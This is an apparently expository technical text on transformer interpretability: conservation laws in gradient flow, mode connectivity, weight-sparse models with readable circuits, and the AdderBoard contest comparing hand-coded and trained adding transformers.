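Nobody has yet decompiled a complete language model into a short program, and Huang and colleagues think such a program probably doesn't exist, since language models learn grammar, facts and many different tasks at once. They think individual skills are more likely to have their own short programs. Researchers have found induction heads in large language models that work like the recovered copying program. The method also covers only models that add position vectors to the token embeddings, whereas most recent language models use rotary encoding.

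Researchers have also studied virtual weights in larger models, but with weaker evidence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, they found that many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference but did not measure how these weights affect the loss. They also developed scores that need less compute, based on how often two features are active together. Turner and colleagues found that similar scores agree well with effectiveness in their tiny model. They suggest developing these scores further, because calculating effectiveness and helpfulness for every kind of weight in a frontier model takes too much compute.

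For large models, Anthropic's researchers have instead mostly traced the connections active on one prompt at a time, which avoids much of the interference but explains only that prompt. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into simpler parts instead of choosing features first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that this method has recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some with superposition. No one has tested whether it separates useful connections from interference in a model where the interference is known. The survey also reports that, for one feature in a language model, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so a simple cut-off could not have separated them.

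## What decides whether training arrives at the design

The three views differ mainly on what training does. If training always ended at one version of the weights, and we could predict which, we could write the design in the same form and compare it with the learned weights entry by entry. We need to explain which weights training reaches among the many that compute the same function, and which procedure it reaches among the several that solve the task.

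### What gradient flow conserves

Theory gives a partial answer on equivalent weights. Take a head without rotary encoding or bias vectors, and let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to its query-key matrix W_Q W_K^T. Gradient flow, with its infinitely small steps, moves each factor against its own gradient. By the chain rule:

```
rate of change of W_Q:   -Z W_K
rate of change of W_K:   -Z^T W_Q
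```

The product rule then gives:

```
rate of change of W_Q^T W_Q:   -(W_K^T Z^T W_Q + W_Q^T Z W_K)
rate of change of W_K^T W_K:   -(W_Q^T Z W_K + W_K^T Z^T W_Q)
```

The two rates are equal, so the difference C = W_Q^T W_Q − W_K^T W_K keeps its starting value throughout training. The training data and the rest of the network affect these rates only through Z, so this holds for any dataset and for a head anywhere in a deep model.

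Suppose each factor is a single number, with W_Q starting at 4 and W_K at 1, and the loss is lowest when their product is 56. The difference of their squares starts at 16 − 1 = 15, and training keeps it at that value. The only positive pair with a product of 56 and a difference of squares of 15 is 8 and 7, so training ends there. If the weights started at 1 and 4, training would end at 7 and 8. Both pairs compute the same function, and the starting weights alone determine which pair training reaches.

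Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that an attention layer has no independent conserved quantities beyond C and its counterpart for values and outputs, W_V^T W_V − W_O W_O^T. Their proof needs the same conditions as the single-layer symmetry theorem. If several query heads share one key matrix, C uses the sum of W_Q^T W_Q over those heads.

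In a head of size 64, the symmetric matrix C has 2,080 independent entries, while the free matrix U has 4,096. The remaining 2,016 dimensions correspond to rotations of the head's internal coordinates. With rotary encoding, the same argument gives only one conserved number for each of the 32 planes, the difference between the squared sizes of that plane's query and key columns.

### Weight decay and the remaining rotation

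Most training runs also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ times its size. This adds −λW_Q and −λW_K to the two rates of change. The terms containing Z still cancel, which leaves:

```
rate of change of C:   -2λ C
C at time t:           e^(-2λt) × (C at the start)
```

The difference therefore shrinks to zero, and the two factors become balanced, with W_Q^T W_Q = W_K^T W_K. This rules out many equivalent versions. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, W_Q and W_K were both the identity matrix, which is balanced. The changed version, with U = (2, 1; 1, 1), is not:

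```
W_Q^T W_Q      W_K^T W_K      C
  5  3           2 -3          3  6
  3  2          -3  5          6 -3
```

The squared entries of each factor add up to 7 here, so both factors have the same overall size, and comparing sizes alone would not reveal the imbalance.

Weight decay still leaves W_Q and W_K free to rotate together, because multiplying both by the same rotation keeps C at zero and does not change the query-key matrix. Gradient flow does not favour any rotation either. If we rotate both starting matrices, their gradients rotate too, and the whole training run is a rotated copy of the original. Normally distributed starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so training is equally likely to end at any rotation. A designer's pattern of zeros in W_Q would appear only by chance, so we still have to multiply W_Q and W_K together before interpreting them.

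Weight decay also affects which function the head learns. For a given query-key matrix, the squared entries of its two factors add up to at least twice the sum of the matrix's singular values, and balanced factors reach this minimum. Decaying the factors therefore penalises the sum of singular values, which pushes weak ones towards zero. A trained head may end up with a lower rank than the design for this reason alone.

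Real training takes steps of finite size, so the conservation law holds only approximately. With a step size of η, the changes of order η cancel, but a change of order η² remains and can build up. Nguyen and Montúfar measured this drift in a six-layer character-level model trained on Shakespeare's text with plain stochastic gradient descent and no weight decay. Over 20,000 updates, the difference C generally drifted less than the sum W_Q^T W_Q + W_K^T W_K, which is not conserved. In two of the layers, however, the corresponding difference for values and outputs drifted less than the sum only for about the first 5,000 updates.

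### Why Adam is different

Most transformers are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, and the derivation fails for both. Both divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as weights with large ones. The rates of change are no longer −Z W_K and −Z^T W_Q, so the terms do not cancel.

In the one-number example, plain gradient descent initially moves W_K four times as fast as W_Q. A simplified Adam that moves both at the same speed would keep their difference at 4 − 1 = 3, instead of conserving the difference of their squares. It would end at about 9.1 and 6.1, whereas gradient flow ends at 8 and 7. AdamW's weight decay still shrinks both factors by the same proportion at every step, but Adam's updates can recreate the imbalance.

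In practice, paired matrices seem to stay close in overall size, since Kim's eight public models needed only mild rescaling to make the sizes equal. Equal sizes do not guarantee full balance, as the example above shows.

Adam also treats rotated weights differently. In the simplified version of Adam, a gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of (1, 0). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the step becomes (1, 1), which is 1.4 times as long. The choice of coordinate axes therefore affects training, even though it doesn't change the function.

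In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why some coordinates of the residual stream have unusually large values when the architecture gives them no special role. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding as causes, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate. The very large entries that QuaRot spreads out by rotation are the same phenomenon.

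A special axis may not be readable, though, and this finding concerns the stream, not the coordinates inside a head. Nguyen and Montúfar leave training methods other than gradient flow to future work, so their theory cannot predict which factors Adam will reach. The combined products remain the safer choice for comparing a trained head with a design.

### Loss barriers

Whether training reaches one solution or many is harder to settle, because two trained models can look different just because of these free choices. Researchers often test this by measuring the loss barrier between the two models. With A and B for their weights and L for the loss, it is:

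```
barrier = largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of
          L(tA + (1-t)B) - t L(A) - (1-t) L(B)
```

Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier on the straight path between their weights is close to zero. This test means little unless the weights are aligned first. For example, if two heads are identical except that the second has both W_Q and W_K multiplied by −1, they have the same query-key matrix. But averaging their weights makes W_Q and W_K zero, so the averaged head attends evenly to everything. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that low-loss straight paths usually don't appear between raw weights, but often do after accounting for symmetries.

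Tran and colleagues ran their alignment tests on a retrained first attention layer both in models with absolute position encoding, which adds a vector to each embedding, and in models with rotary encoding. The table gives the loss barrier that remained, as a percentage of the barrier without alignment:

| Task | Encoding | Heads matched | Rotation added | Full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | absolute | 78.3% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
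| CIFAR-10 (images) | rotary | 79.1% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | absolute | 91.4% | 15.7% | 10.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | rotary | 88.7% | 16.4% | 11.1% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia text) | absolute | 61.8% | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia text) | rotary | 62.4% | 11.3% | 7.4% |

After full alignment, the barrier remained less than one percentage point higher in rotary models, while results for the same setting typically varied by two or three points. These figures give little support to Tran and colleagues' conclusion that connectivity depends crucially on the position encoding.

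How much of the model was retrained mattered far more. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaging two models that differed only in their first transformer layer gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the originals. When the whole model was retrained, the averaged model scored 29.7% and the originals 85.2%. On the WikiText-103 language data, the loss after matching was 3.73 for a retrained first attention layer, 3.75 for all attention layers and 5.18 for the whole model.

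Other researchers have had more success with whole models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, reported the first low- and zero-barrier paths between independently trained image transformers and between GPT-2 models. In June 2026, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to larger public models. They first align the models by comparing weights, then use gradient descent to adjust the rotations and other free matrices so that the blended models have a low loss. They tried adjusting one model towards the other and adjusting both at once:

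| Model | No alignment | Weights compared | One model adjusted | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 0.18 means the worst blend typically gives the correct token about 16% less probability than the original models do. The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. Li and Shen suspect that differences in training data, initialisation or optimisation explain the gap.

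### What a remaining barrier means

These results show how easily a search can miss a good alignment. Comparing weights barely lowered the barrier for the smallest model in the table and raised it for the other two, yet a much better alignment existed in every case. Adjusting both models beat adjusting one. Li and Shen proved that any pair of adjustments can be rewritten as a single adjustment to one model, so the gain must come from an easier search.

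A better alignment may exist, so the barrier that Tran and colleagues found between whole models is weak evidence that the models use different procedures. A barrier that remains after a thorough search for alignments can still be informative. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that models without a linear path between them rely on different attributes of the input. It also derives new cases in which linear connectivity fails.

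A low barrier is only limited evidence that two models work the same way. If they were exact reparameterisations of each other, a perfect alignment would make their weights identical and the barrier would be zero. A barrier of 0.18 after fitting many free parameters to the loss shows that the models are compatible enough to blend on that kind of text, but not that each head does the same thing in both. It also does not show that either model matches a design, because two trained models can be similar to each other and both differ from what a person would write.

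Testing whether training arrives at the design requires comparing the trained weights with the design itself. Von Oswald and colleagues did this for regression by averaging their trained and designed layers, and they found no loss in accuracy. In bracket matching, however, attention patterns learned from different random starts differed from each other almost as much as random patterns do. Training clearly favours one solution on some tasks and not on others.

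### Constraining training so that the weights are readable

Researchers can also restrict training to weights that people can read. An early example is the Transformer Programs of Friedman, Wettig and Chen. Their model keeps each variable in its own block of the residual stream, and training selects which variables each attention head reads. The head also learns a table that links each value of the query variable to exactly one value of the key variable. Training uses a smooth approximation of these choices, which are then converted into Python code. The restriction weakened performance on longer inputs, and even a readable procedure may not be the textbook one, since the learned sorting program uses heuristics.

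*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, uses a looser constraint. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each AdamW step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models.

The sparsity constraint removes much of the freedom inside a head. Multiplying sparse factors by a typical U or N would fill in their zeros, which the training rule forbids. Reordering or rescaling the coordinates keeps the zeros, so those changes remain possible. The individual entries of W_Q and W_K are therefore much more meaningful than in an ordinary model.

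To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on general code.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections and looks like something a person might design. An early feed-forward layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. Its query is constant, so the last position attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

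Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head attends evenly to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets, much like the uniform-attention solutions that Wen and colleagues derived. A second head then applies a threshold to this average. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this error. The successful prediction is stronger evidence for their interpretation of the circuit than a diagram would be, because nobody had set out to find the error.

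*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, which was not true of the dense models it tested.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to be as efficient, and they had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in smaller models, some concepts were spread over several components that also did other jobs.

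A readable sparse model also doesn't necessarily explain a dense one, because the sparsity constraint may have led training to a different solution. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with maps that translate between its internal state and that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. Both examples were hand-picked, so they show that the approach can work but not how often.

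### How small can an adding transformer be?

An architecture may be able to represent a design that training never finds. A public contest called AdderBoard gives some idea of how large this gap can be, because it has separate leaderboards for trained weights and weights set by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos started it after asking two AI coding tools to train the smallest possible transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers. Their models had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters.

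An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random test sums right. It must contain a self-attention layer and write its answer one token at a time, and the surrounding code must not do any of the adding. Trained entries can use any general-purpose learning algorithm. A number shared by several parts of the model counts once towards the total. Learned position encodings count too, but fixed ones do not.

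| | Smallest hand-coded | Smallest trained |
|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | 36 | 311 |
| Later leaderboard | 10 | 62 |

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, March 2026) reported a trained model with 57 parameters that passed all 10,010 tests, including 10 special cases with extreme values and long carries. (Claude is Anthropic's AI model.) The trained model still has almost six times as many parameters as the 10-parameter design.

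The count measures how few numbers are needed to specify the weights, which depends heavily on what the architecture already fixes, so this gap does not show that the trained models add in a different way. For example, the 4 by 4 position block of the previous-token head has 16 parameters if training sets each entry separately, but only one if the architecture supplies the shifted diagonal and leaves just its scale free. The attention can be exactly the same in both cases.

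MicroAdder cut its parameter count in many similar ways. A table of two numbers for each of the ten digits would take 20 parameters, but the model places the digits at equal steps along an arc, which takes three. An earlier version allowed an ellipse, but training made it almost circular, with an axis ratio of 1.005, so fixing it as a circle removed a parameter and changed little else. Following a hand-coded model, Zarechnev and Claude also used one matrix for both queries and keys and rotated the queries by a learned angle.

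Hand-coded entries can differ from each other just as much. The 36-parameter entry has two layers and makes attention fall by a factor of ten with each step of distance, so the attention pattern reflects the place value of the digits. The 10-parameter entry has one layer and uses a rotary encoding that repeats every 19 positions. It is smaller because it uses a different construction, and the parameter counts don't show which of the two entries a trained model would resemble.

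The contest gives better evidence about what helps training reach a solution. Long carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, almost never occur in random sums. When Zarechnev and Claude put many more of them into the early training data and then phased them out on a fixed schedule, a 74-parameter model succeeded from all three random starts. A 75-parameter model trained earlier, with fewer such sums and a schedule that reacted to accuracy, had succeeded from only about one in ten. Three runs is a small sample, but the architectures were nearly identical, so most of the difference probably came from the training data and schedule.

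Small changes to the architecture also changed the solution. The 67-parameter model used its normalisation weights mainly to amplify one of the coordinates that encode digits. The 57-parameter version, which had to use one matrix for three different jobs, amplified a position coordinate instead. Both models add correctly, but neither set of weights would be a good guide to interpreting the other.

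A fairer test of whether training can reach a design would use the same architecture for the hand-coded and trained models. One could start training from the hand-coded weights and from slightly disturbed copies of them. If the weights returned to the design, but training from random weights never reached it, the design would be a stable solution that is hard to find. If the weights moved away while the loss kept falling, training would be leading to a different solution. To test whether the two models add in the same way, one could swap the internal carry signal between two sums and check whether the same digit changes in both models.
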